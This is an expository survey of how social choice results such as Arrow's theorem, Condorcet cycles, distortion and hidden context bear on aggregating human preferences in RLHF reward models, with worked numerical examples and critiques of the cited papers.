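Ann prefers no swearing, so her right to decide about her own conversations rules out the model swearing only at her. Ben prefers swearing, so his right rules out swearing at nobody. That leaves swearing only at Ben, but both of them would rather the model swore only at Ann, so unanimity rules that out too.

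Mishra's example, about whether a political party is fascist, doesn't quite work, because with the rankings he gives, the output "not fascist" breaks none of the conditions. The theorem is still sound. Mishra concludes from it that a democratically trained model will always violate some users' private ethical preferences, and that universal alignment through RLHF is therefore impossible.

This conclusion is too strong. The conflict between Ann and Ben arises because each cares so much about how the assistant treats the other. If both cared only about their own conversations, an assistant that treated them differently would satisfy them both. A single policy that has to treat everybody alike does violate some people's wishes, but that is obvious without a theorem.

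Mishra concludes that developers should disclose the voting rule they use to combine annotators' judgements, for instance in the model card (the document that describes a model), or agree on a common rule. He also wants them to build models for particular groups and tasks instead of one model for everyone. The case for disclosure is good and hardly depends on Arrow's theorem, since companies with identical annotators can end up with different models just by using different voting rules. The case for narrower models is weaker, because Arrow's theorem applies even to two people, so a smaller group helps only if its members agree more.

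### Impossibility when the rule sees only a sample

The voting rules in Arrow's theorem take as input everyone's complete ranking of a fixed list of options, which AI developers never have. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that differences like this mean the classical results do not apply directly to RLHF. Qiu addresses part of this problem with a version of Arrow's theorem for samples.

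Each sample is again one person's judgement on one issue, but an issue can now have several possible outcomes, and the rule has to rank them for every issue. Qiu requires unanimity and independence to hold only with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows. He also requires convergence, which means that the rule must settle on an order for any two outcomes unless the population is split exactly evenly between them. This excludes rules such as copying one randomly drawn annotator, which never settle however much data they get. He doesn't need to assume that there is no dictator, because the samples are anonymous and the rule therefore can't single anyone out.

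If there are three or more outcomes and people may rank them in any order, no rule meets all these conditions. More data doesn't help, because a large enough sample only reveals the population's preferences, which Arrow's theorem already takes as given. If every issue has just two outcomes, there are no irrelevant alternatives, and a majority vote works well.

Real models can't produce every combination of rankings, since their architecture and earlier training exclude some. Qiu's stronger theorem shows how much freedom brings the impossibility back. For a given issue, we can draw an arrow from outcome u to outcome v if the system could always switch from ranking v just above u to ranking u above v without changing anything else. If the arrows form a loop through at least three outcomes, the system can order those outcomes in any way, and no rule meets the (suitably strengthened) conditions.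 Qiu also shows that, in a precise sense, the impossibility requires such a loop.

One example is a jury that sentences two burglars, one who stole $5,000 and one who stole $50,000. If the jury refuses to punish the smaller theft more harshly than the larger one, it can always switch to a milder sentence for the smaller theft, but not always to a harsher one. The allowed switches therefore don't form a loop. A constrained system can avoid the contradiction in this way, but only because certain answers were ruled out before anyone voted.

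### How likely a cycle is in theory

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every possible set of rankings, but the sets that cause problems might be rare. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely those sets are under certain assumptions.

Suppose a reward model only has to give one response a higher score than another whenever more than half of the annotators prefer it, however small the majority. When no pair is tied, such scores exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. If there is a cycle, no reward model can meet this requirement, whether or not it uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Any longer cycle also contains a cycle of three responses, so it is enough to check triples.

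Their main result is that with n responses and at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. A cycle therefore becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows. (Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, which is a mistake.)

Suppose three annotators rank a set of responses independently, with every ranking equally likely. They can rank any three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these (one in 18) produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a longer list of n responses is divided into separate triples, the order within each triple is independent of the others, so the chance that no triple contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The probability of a cycle is therefore at least about 43% with 30 responses and at least about 99.7% with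 300.

Annotators mostly agree that a fluent answer beats gibberish, so some rankings are more likely than others. Liu and colleagues therefore also prove the result for the Luce model, in which each response has a weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The theorem requires all the weights to lie between two fixed positive limits. If the upper limit is nine times the lower one, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another cannot exceed 90%, however bad the other response is.

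In the Luce model, an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(y′)), where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with log λ as the score, so the population as a whole has no cycles and a reward model could represent its preferences perfectly. The cycles come from asking only a few people. If the list of responses is fixed and their weights all differ, hiring more annotators makes the cycles disappear. The theorem shows that small panels judging many responses will contradict themselves somewhere, but it isn't evidence that the public's preferences are cyclic.

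A single cycle in a long list of responses may also do little harm. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them, with between 51% and 53% of the vote. The fourth is therefore a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other one head-to-head. But they prove that under their assumptions such winners become rare as the list grows. With three annotators, the probability that a list of n responses has one falls roughly as 1/√n.

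### Preferences along a line

Arrow's theorem applies only if people can hold any possible ranking. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* lists the best-known restriction on rankings, single-peaked preferences. For example, if responses differ only in length, preferences are single-peaked when each person has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal in either direction.

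When people are lined up by their ideal lengths, the middle person's favourite response beats any longer one in a majority vote, because everyone whose ideal is the same or shorter also prefers it, and together they are more than half. It beats any shorter one for the same reason. With an odd number of people, majorities never form a cycle, and ranking responses by majority vote meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Single-peaked preferences rule out Condorcet's example, where each response is somebody's last choice, because nobody ranks the middle one of three responses last.

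Length was the most common cause of disagreement in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined. But responses also differ in tone, caution and politics, and cycles can return when people care about two or more such qualities.

Restricting preferences to single-peaked ones doesn't fix the standard fit either. The five annotators in the table above have single-peaked preferences, with B in the middle and A and C at the ends. The median annotator likes A best, and A beats both B and C by majority vote, but the Bradley–Terry fit still ranks B first. A developer would have to use a different rule to benefit from the restriction.

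### Comparable strengths of preference

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only people's rankings. If people could also report how much they value each response on a common scale, a developer could rank responses by average welfare. This rule would satisfy unanimity and have no dictator. It would also be independent of irrelevant alternatives, because the comparison between A and B would depend only on how much people value A and B.

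Knowing how strong the five annotators' preferences are would also settle whether B should win. Suppose the three who like A best give it a utility of 1 and give B some utility u, while the other two give B 1 and A 0. A's average is 0.6, and B's is (3u + 2)/5. B has the higher average if u is more than one third, and A does if u is less. The rankings are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only rankings can pick the option with the higher average in both.

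This is probably the most satisfying way to avoid the impossibility result in theory, but it brings back the problem of comparing one person's utilities with another's and gives people an incentive to exaggerate their preferences.

### One annotator per comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well if it can pass over the response that a majority prefers to every other. They point out that companies usually pay only one annotator to judge each pair. Every win probability in the data is then 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score depends only on how many rivals it beats. A response that beats all of them must come first. They prove that under this condition the fitted scores put a Condorcet winner first if the data contain one, and recover the complete majority ranking if there is one. (Strictly, an unbeaten response has no finite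 best score, because the loss keeps falling as its lead grows.)

A developer with several annotators per pair can get the same guarantee by keeping only the majority's choice, as many already do. The Copeland rule ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. Among the five annotators, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. The Copeland rule still violates independence, as Arrow's theorem implies it must.

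With one annotator per pair, however, the "majority" is a single person. Suppose a different randomly chosen member of the population in the table judges each pair. A beats both rivals 36% of the time, and B beats both 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the three answers form a cycle and their scores are equal. A therefore comes first less often than B, even though most of the population prefers A to each rival, because the guarantee covers only the votes the developer collected. A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts judged by different people. Averaging over them approximately recovers the population's win probabilities and the Borda ranking.

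Sometimes one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, as OpenAI's annotators did for InstructGPT with between four and nine responses at a time. The data for that prompt can't contain a cycle because they come from one person's ranking, which makes that person a dictator in Arrow's sense. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of RLHF "largely incidental", since it results from saving money on annotation.

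They also suggest judging a system by whether it produces any two responses in proportion to their support, as the necklace model does at β = 1. They call this preference matching and prove that it is possible for all pairs at once only if the population fits the Bradley–Terry model. In Condorcet's example, A would have to be twice as common as B, B twice as common as C, and C twice as common as A, which is impossible. RLHF achieves preference matching when it is possible, but it fails another of their conditions, fairness between subgroups whose preferences don't fit the model.

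### How often cycles occur in practice

Elections provide the best data on how often there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 local council elections in Scotland. In 22,309 online polls, where anyone can put any question to any group, the share was only 74%.

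*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wider range of data, including sports results and rankings of cities, and finds a Condorcet winner in 86% of cases overall but in 37% of the city rankings. Another 28% of the city rankings had no Condorcet winner because of ties, with at least one city losing to no other but tying with some. In the remaining 35% or so, every city lost to another, which implies a cycle. When a Condorcet winner existed, all the voting rules usually chose it. The Borda rule did worst on Formula 1 results, where it still chose the Condorcet winner 77% of the time.

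These figures suggest that cycles are rare when many voters choose between a few well-known candidates, and more common when the options differ in many ways. Language-model responses look more like the cities than like candidates for a Scottish council, but nobody seems to have published how often cycles occur among them. Pásztor and colleagues cite reports of cycles in human feedback and in judgements by language models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests reward models on sets of 216 to 363 cycles, but it constructs these from existing ratings by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, so they don't show how often cycles arise naturally.

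Much of the public data has only two responses per prompt, so it can't reveal a cycle. Measuring how often cycles occur would require at least three responses to each prompt and enough annotators on every pair to tell a real majority from chance.

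## How the reward model's features and sample of responses change the outcome

A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores only if each response can be given any score, regardless of the other responses' scores. Real reward models don't meet this condition, because they must also score responses that nobody has compared. They compute each score from features, the numbers that a language model produces when it processes a prompt and a response, so responses with similar features tend to get similar scores. Borda scores also depend on which other responses are in the sample. Changing the features or the sample can change which response ranks first, even if nobody's preferences change.

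### Ranking a response below one that everyone likes less

The simplest reward model, which Zhu and colleagues also assumed, scores a response as a weighted sum of fixed features, so training only chooses the weights. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) call this case linear social choice in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*.

A weighted sum of features can't always produce every ranking of the responses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three responses spaced evenly along a single feature. The middle response always comes second, so only two of the six possible rankings are available.

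Ge and colleagues prove that this kind of reward model can violate unanimity. For every annotator and every pair of responses, the model pays a penalty ℓ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)). The theorem covers any penalty that can fall below ℓ(0), its value when the two scores are equal, and that is either strictly convex or convex and never decreasing. The logistic loss qualifies, and so do the exponential and hinge losses. For each such loss there are responses and annotators for which the fitted model scores one response below another that every annotator likes less. Neither missing data nor strange preferences cause the failure. The developer in the theorem has every annotator's complete ranking, and each ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features. (Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof, which is easy to fix.)

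A small example, based on the one in their proof, has four responses and two features:

| Response | Length in words | Accuracy out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 90 |
| B | 200 | 90 |
| C | 100 | 40 |
| D | 90 | 41 |

Suppose 70% of annotators like long answers but would give up 20 words for one more point of accuracy, and they rank the responses A, B, D, C. The other 30% like short answers, would accept only one extra word for each point, and rank the responses D, C, B, A. Everyone prefers D to C.

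If annotators compare every pair, the fitted logistic model adds about 0.0029 to a response's score for each word and 0.0083 for each point of accuracy, so one point counts as much as about three words. D is one point more accurate than C but ten words shorter, so its score is about 0.02 lower. The model therefore predicts that 49.5% of people prefer D, although everyone does.

The fit undervalues accuracy because annotators report which response they prefer but not how strongly. A and B differ only in length, and A beats B by 70 to 30. B beats C by the same margin, although B is both 100 words longer and 50 points more accurate. The extra accuracy doesn't change the split, and a fit to A, B and C alone would give accuracy a weight of zero. The unanimous comparison between D and C is evidence that accuracy matters, but the two responses differ so little that the comparison has only a small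 effect on the weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure in terms of a "budget". If annotators agreed about everything, the fit could scale up its weights without limit and get every comparison right. When they disagree, large reward gaps between responses add to the loss, which keeps the weights small. The fit then prioritizes the comparisons that most affect the total loss, which are those in common feature directions or between very different responses. As a result, it can rank two similar responses in the opposite order to the one annotators unanimously prefer.

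Ge and colleagues show that taking a majority vote on each pair of responses before training can restore the complete majority ranking when there is one and the features can express it. But they also prove that every rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair and must output a weighted sum of features violates unanimity for some population.

A rule that does respect unanimity fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous pair. For m responses, this requires solving on the order of m² small optimisation problems, which is feasible for hundreds of responses but awkward for the millions in a real dataset. The rule also depends on the features being able to express every annotator's ranking. If no set of weights orders all the unanimous pairs correctly,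 it returns no ranking.

Nasipuri and colleagues used real rankings to measure how often a Bradley–Terry fit reverses a preference that most or all voters share. The Habermas Machine dataset contains 2,710 elections, in each of which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written for a deliberation. The researchers used 500 elections (2,000 statements) at a time and described each statement by 768 features from a standard text-embedding model. The fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs and 22.7% of the pairs on which a majority, but not everyone, agreed.

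The alternative method adds a small correction for each response to the weighted sum, chooses weights that keep these corrections small, and then discards the corrections. It reversed 0.44% of the unanimous pairs and 1.72% of the others. Both methods were fitted to these rankings, so the reversals don't show how either would do on new responses. Still, unanimity failures look real but uncommon here, and overruled majorities are ten times as frequent.

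Five annotators can easily agree on which of two responses is better, but thousands rarely will. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore think the result matters most when a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, take the place of human annotators and an AI judge compares responses under each one. The reward model could then give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

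### Balancing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether developers can keep the usual training method and change the data instead. Each comparison has a direction and a distance, given by the difference between the two responses' features. They prove that a weighted-sum reward model respects unanimity if at least two annotators have different preferences and the comparisons cover all directions evenly at the same distance. The result holds for the logistic loss and many others, and it extends to pairs that nobody compared.

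The proof uses the fact that, on such data, an annotator's total loss depends only on the size of the fitted weights and their angle to the annotator's own weights. If the fitted weights ranked a unanimous pair wrongly, we could turn them towards the direction that everyone prefers, without changing their size, and reduce their angle to every annotator's weights. Every annotator's loss would fall, so the original weights were not the best fit.

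A developer can easily make the distances equal by dividing each difference in features by its size before computing the loss. Both conditions are necessary. The paper gives a counterexample, with a proof completed by GPT-6, in which the directions are perfectly even but the distances vary, and unanimity fails.

Covering directions evenly is much harder. Reweighting can give rare comparisons more weight, but it can't add directions that are missing from the data, so a developer might have to collect new comparisons. The theorem also assumes a continuous spread of comparisons, and the paper doesn't state how many real comparisons would approximate that spread closely enough. It proposes reweighting real datasets as future research but doesn't prove that this works.

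The majority can still lose on perfectly balanced data. Dong and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy with restoring majority consistency too, but Hollender and Kraiczy's paper proves that it fails. Hollender and Kraiczy also aren't sure that majority consistency is desirable, because with two camps, following the majority on every pair would mean switching entirely from one camp's preferences to the other's when the second camp's support rises from 49% to 51%.

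More fundamentally, whether the data are balanced depends on how one measures the features. In the example above, measuring length in words instead of hundreds of words changes the direction of most comparisons, so data balanced in one unit are unbalanced in the other. Reweighting also gives less weight to common comparisons, which may be common because they involve choices users actually face.

### Paraphrases of the same answer

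The sample of responses can decide the winner even when the reward model can give each response any score. Of the five annotators in the previous section, three rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B has the highest Borda score and comes first, although 60% of the annotators prefer A to B.

Now suppose the model that generates the responses words answer A in several ways, and annotators split evenly between the versions. B beats each new version only 40% of the time, while A beats it 50% of the time. Adding two paraphrases of A to the sample makes A and B tie, and adding a third puts A first. Paraphrases of C would help B instead, because B beats C every time, while A beats C only 60% of the time.

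The outcome now depends on how often the generating model restated each answer, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Language models produce many such near-duplicates because their samples cluster around a few typical answers. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but reworded or reordered versions are harder to detect.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang address the effect of near-duplicate responses in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). Halpern and colleagues, including all three, set out the definition and the remedy. A method is robust to near-duplicates if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly the same score and changes all previous scores by an arbitrarily small amount. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training does not meet this definition.

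The remedy is to give each response a weight according to how much of the space of possible responses it represents. Pick a point in that space at random and find the nearest response in the sample. The weight w(y) is the chance that the nearest response is y. Training then minimises

sum over pairs of w(y) · w(y′) · p(y, y′) · log(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))),

plus a penalty on large scores.

If all possible responses lie on a line from 0 to 1, with A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, each has a weight of 0.5. Adding a paraphrase of A at 0.22 splits A's weight into 0.21 and 0.30 and reduces B's only to 0.49. The two versions of A together count for about as much as A did alone. In the example with five annotators, if A, B and C start with equal weights and all versions of A share A's third, B stays first however many paraphrases of A the sample contains.

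The guarantee requires people's preferences to change gradually between similar responses, and whether they do depends on how similarity is measured. Instructions to take a medicine and not to take it may differ by one word, but people feel very differently about them. If the measure puts them close together, the method treats them as two versions of one answer. A developer who uses the weighted loss therefore still has to decide which differences between answers matter.

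A bizarre response far from all the others can also get as much weight as a whole cluster of sensible ones, because the weights measure how much space a response represents, regardless of how good or likely it is. Comparisons with that response then have a large influence on the scores of all the others.

### Merged responses and exposed cycles

The reward model must also give two responses the same score if their features are identical, whatever people think of them. Dong and colleagues work out the consequences of this constraint and how it interacts with Condorcet cycles.

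They start from the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, which requires knowing every win probability p(y, y′). A reward model's excess loss is the amount by which it falls short of this. Let q(y, y′) be the average of the true win probabilities over all pairs that the features can't tell apart from (y, y′). Then, averaging over randomly drawn pairs,

excess loss = average KL(p, q) + average KL(q, σ(r(y) − r(y′))).

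The first term is the information lost by merging responses. The second is the error from fitting a single set of scores to the averages that remain, and Condorcet cycles keep this error above zero. The split is exact because a reward model must make the same prediction for every pair that its features can't distinguish, so it can fit only the averages. The same split holds for DPO.

Their example adds binary features to the Condorcet cycle from the previous section, in which two thirds of people prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first:

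| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |

A model that uses only feature 1 can't distinguish the first response from the third. One of them beats the second response with two thirds of the vote and the other loses to it by the same margin, so the average is a half. The cycle has disappeared from the averages and the fitting cost is zero, but merging has lost information worth 0.038. (Dong and colleagues draw the two responses in a pair independently, so a third of the pairs contain the same response twice and add nothing to the loss.)

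A model that uses both features loses no information, but it now has to fit the whole cycle. Equal scores are still the best available, and they give a loss of 0.038. The extra feature moves the entire loss from one term to the other without changing the total.

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) · P.

e is the average squared difference between p and q. P is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least δ, with each cycle weighted by s(1 − s), where s is the vote share of its largest majority. ℓ is log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)), which increases with the margin δ. In the example, the bound is 0.037 with one feature and 0.012 with both, while the true excess is 0.038 in both cases. The bound is correct, but changes in it don't reliably indicate changes in the loss.

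The result assumes that each annotator has a utility for every response and chooses with logistic noise. It also assumes that the features are nested, meaning that any responses merged under a richer set of features were already merged under the poorer set. Under these assumptions, adding features can't increase e. The result for the cycle term is weaker. Adding features can't reduce a lower limit on P, but it can reduce P itself.

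On each pair, the reward model's prediction must also be no further from one half than q is. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but it forces two responses to have equal scores whenever q is exactly one half. If people split evenly between two responses, and one of them does much better against all the others, the best Bradley–Terry fit would break this condition.

### Whether a bigger model helps

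Dong and colleagues tested the tradeoff on synthetic data and three real datasets: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi), and human judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). They used pretrained text encoders to turn the jokes, sushi and conversations into features, and varied the number of features. In each case, adding features reduced the information lost by merging but increased the error from fitting the scores. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The paper plots these results without giving the values, so it is hard to say how large the effect is. Only MT-Bench involves responses from language models.

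A reward model with more features can always ignore the new ones, so adding features never raises the lowest loss it can reach, at least when the features are nested and the scoring layer is flexible enough. Their conclusion that a reward model can have too many features therefore can't be right for the best possible fit. If the total rises with the number of features, the cause must be something else, such as incomplete training or features that aren't nested. The DPO experiments kept the policy fixed as the number of features changed, so nothing was refitted to use the extra detail.

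A bigger reward model can therefore recover distinctions that a smaller one loses, if there is enough data to train it. But it can't remove cycles in the population's preferences, so the excess loss in Condorcet's example stays at 0.038 whatever features the model uses.

Dong and colleagues also consider training the features and the scores together while the policy keeps moving towards high-scoring responses. They prove that this process has no built-in tendency to find the best tradeoff, and that it can settle only when all the responses the policy still produces have the same score. The second result is less worrying than it sounds, because their version has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so one would expect the policy to keep moving until all its responses score the same.

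Unanimity also becomes easier to satisfy as the model grows, but no model size guarantees it for every dataset. A weighted sum of d features can give any scores to as many as d + 1 responses, unless their features line up in a special way, and when the scores are unrestricted, the Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimity. But the same weights apply to every prompt, so the limit of d + 1 applies to the total number of responses across all prompts. The Habermas Machine experiment had 2,000 responses and 768 features, and commercial training uses far more responses.

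Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible scoring functions. If the score is a polynomial of degree k, it can fail with two features, three annotators and k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Higher degrees need larger counterexamples, but one exists for every degree. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded weights, and conjecture that it extends to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, if the features or the architecture are fixed. Both proofs use responses carefully placed to make the fit go wrong, so they don't show that a large reward model would often fail on ordinary data.

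Near-duplicate responses, such as paraphrases, change the ranking even when the reward model can assign any score to each response. A larger reward model would reproduce this effect more accurately, so a developer who wants to avoid it has to change the sample of responses or the weights in the loss.

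## What pairwise comparisons cannot reveal about a population

A reward model could match every win probability exactly and still give the higher score to a response that serves people worse on average, because win probabilities contain little information about how strong people's preferences are.

Take two responses, A and B, and measure preferences on the Bradley–Terry scale, where someone who prefers a response by d units chooses it with probability σ(d). A quarter of the population prefers A by 4 units and chooses it 98.2% of the time. The other three quarters prefer B by about 0.67 units, so they choose A only 33.9% of the time. Overall, A's share of the comparisons is

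0.25 × 0.982 + 0.75 × 0.339 = 0.50.

A completely indifferent population would also split 50/50. But in the divided population, a quarter of people favour A by 4 units and the rest favour B by 0.67, so A leads by about 0.5 units on average (0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 0.67). Swapping the names of the responses gives a third population, which favours B by about 0.5 units on average and still splits 50/50. With one comparison from each anonymous person, no amount of data can distinguish these three populations.

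The problem arises because the logistic function flattens as leads grow. Doubling a lead from 2 to 4 only raises the chance of choosing the favoured response from 88% to 98%, so strong preferences have less effect per unit than weak ones. If each unit instead added 12.5 percentage points to the chance, A would win 56.25% of the comparisons, and a developer could calculate the average lead from that figure. Halpern and colleagues point out that only a linear relationship allows this. With any other relationship, two populations can have the same win probabilities but different average welfare, even when there are only two responses.

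### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats disagreement between people as one case of hidden context, which it defines as anything that affects annotators' answers but isn't an input to the reward model. An annotator's identity is hidden context, and so is the instruction they followed if a developer mixes comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness.

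In one paper's main example, a company trains an assistant to help students apply to college, using feedback from its customers. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grants out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

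A Borda score treats the two groups this way because it converts each person's utilities into percentiles. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a response's Borda score is the average, over people, of the share of responses that each person likes less than that one. A student whose future depends on the grant information can rank it first but can't show how much more they value it than the alternatives.

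Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Each person's utility for a response can be written as the population average plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response, then, under a mild further condition, the fitted scores rank responses by average utility. This is because the difference between two such deviations is symmetrically distributed, so most people prefer whichever response in a pair has the higher average utility. In the example with A and B, the difference isn't symmetric because a few people have a large stake and many have a small one.

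A Bradley–Terry fit can fail to choose the option with the highest average welfare even when the majority agrees with the average on every pair. In the earlier example with five annotators, A can come first both by majority and by average welfare, but the fit still chooses B. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited anonymous comparisons.

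Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version the model estimates a mean m and a spread s for each response and predicts

P(y preferred to y′) = Φ((m(y) − m(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response with a large spread wins some comparisons against excellent rivals and loses some against terrible ones, so the model can often recognize it as divisive.

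They tested the method on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In this mixed data, the responses themselves explained 53% of the variation in estimated utility, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, so the method had detected that information affecting the comparisons was missing.

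A distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response, can be made more cautious by scoring each response near the bottom of its range, at the level it exceeds 99% of the time. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Cautious scoring reduced this to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since the same distributional model preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time without it.

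Caution makes sense when the low scores represent harm, but it also penalizes any response that one group dislikes and another badly needs. The impossibility result still applies, because the method uses the same anonymous comparisons. In the example with A and B, equal means fit the 50/50 split perfectly, however large or small the spreads are.

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) try another way to infer strength of preference from ordinary comparisons. They assume that each comparison has its own sensitivity, drawn from a distribution learned along with the policy. This raised the win rate of a small model, Pythia-2.8B, by 11.2 points over ordinary DPO, as judged by another language model. But the sensitivity is always positive, so under this model a 50/50 split can only mean that the two responses are equally good. The method may fit data better where people differ in decisiveness,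 but it can't recover the missing 0.5 units.

### What a single policy needs to know about its annotators

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider a policy that has to serve several types of people, each with its own reward function. They prove that, under weak conditions, the combined reward it maximizes must be a weighted sum of the types' rewards, plus an optional constant. This is because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Suppose one type gets 1 from response y and 3 from y′, while another gets 5 from y and 2 from y′. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off type prefers y′, where the lowest reward is 2 rather than 1. Adding 10 to all of the first type's rewards wouldn't change any comparison, but the lowest reward would then be 5 for y and 2 for y′, so the developer would prefer y. The average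 reward is 0.5 higher for y in both cases.

This shows that comparisons lack the common zero point that a rule protecting the worst-off needs, but not that such a rule is unfair or mistaken. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because other weights would need a special justification, but they accept that a policymaker might have one, such as reducing inequality.

The impossibility extends to any continuous model of choice. If there are at least two responses and two types of people, no method can learn the ranking of responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons. A broad class of standard estimators can't even learn how much one response's lead over another varies between types.

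Linking two answers from the same annotator makes that variation measurable. Suppose each person compares A and B twice, with independent errors. Then 25% of people in the indifferent population choose A both times, compared with 33% in the divided one, because people with real preferences are more consistent. Shirali and colleagues estimate such probabilities from these pairs of answers and use them to correct DPO.

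The correction is approximate. Two answers per person still can't distinguish our divided population from its mirror image, where the average favours B, because 33% choose A twice in both. Three answers would distinguish them, because 27% choose A every time when the average favours A and 22% do when it favours B. But a person who sees the same question again may remember their last answer and repeat it, which makes an indifferent person look consistent too.

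With much more information, a developer can find the best policy exactly. Suppose the types are equally common and someone from each type judges every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that they all choose A rather than all choosing B are

exp(sum of the types' leads for A).

The example can be treated as four types, one with a lead of 4 for A and three with a lead of 0.67 for B. If leads for B count as negative, the four leads add up to about 2, so unanimous panels favour A by 7.4 to 1. Dividing the logarithm of 7.4 by the number of types recovers the average lead of 0.5.

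Panels of four are unanimous only 4.4% of the time here, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three annotator types, discarding data is unavoidable if the developer trains the policy directly on a loss that depends on the responses only through the policy and the starting model. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores uses all the data, but the developer must train and store more models and know each annotator's type.

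An experiment with the language model Llama-3-8B simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model trained on anonymous answers agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases, and one trained on unanimous answers in 93.9%. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The standard method of training on anonymous answers scored only about four points lower in this population, so the impossibility result doesn't imply that anonymous comparisons are useless.

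### Distortion

Since nobody can guarantee the best policy, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far short a method can fall. They measure this by distortion, a concept from voting theory:

distortion of a rule = worst case, over all populations, of (best achievable average welfare) / (average welfare of the policy the rule chooses).

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in some population the rule achieves only half of what was possible. The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons, so a shortage of data does not cause the loss.

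Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person with utilities u prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(η · (u(y) − u(y′))).

The number η measures how reliably people choose the response that is better for them. People choose almost at random when η is small, but when it is large they nearly always choose the better response, even if the difference is slight. Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but here β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

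Their main result is that if each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

This is close to η/2 when η is large. For RLHF without the penalty, the distortion is at most the square of this number, and it is at least about η as η grows:

| η | Chance of choosing a worthless response over an ideal one | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty |
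|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.6 as a plausible value and call 2.34 "quite reasonable" for a worst case. Nash learning from human feedback, a method that looks for a policy that no alternative beats on average, reaches the lower limit exactly.

The formula compares the influence of weak and strong preferences. A person's expected net vote for a response is the chance that they choose it minus the chance that they don't. With η = 4, a slight preference produces about 2 net votes per unit of utility, while the strongest possible preference produces only 0.96, a ratio of 2.07.

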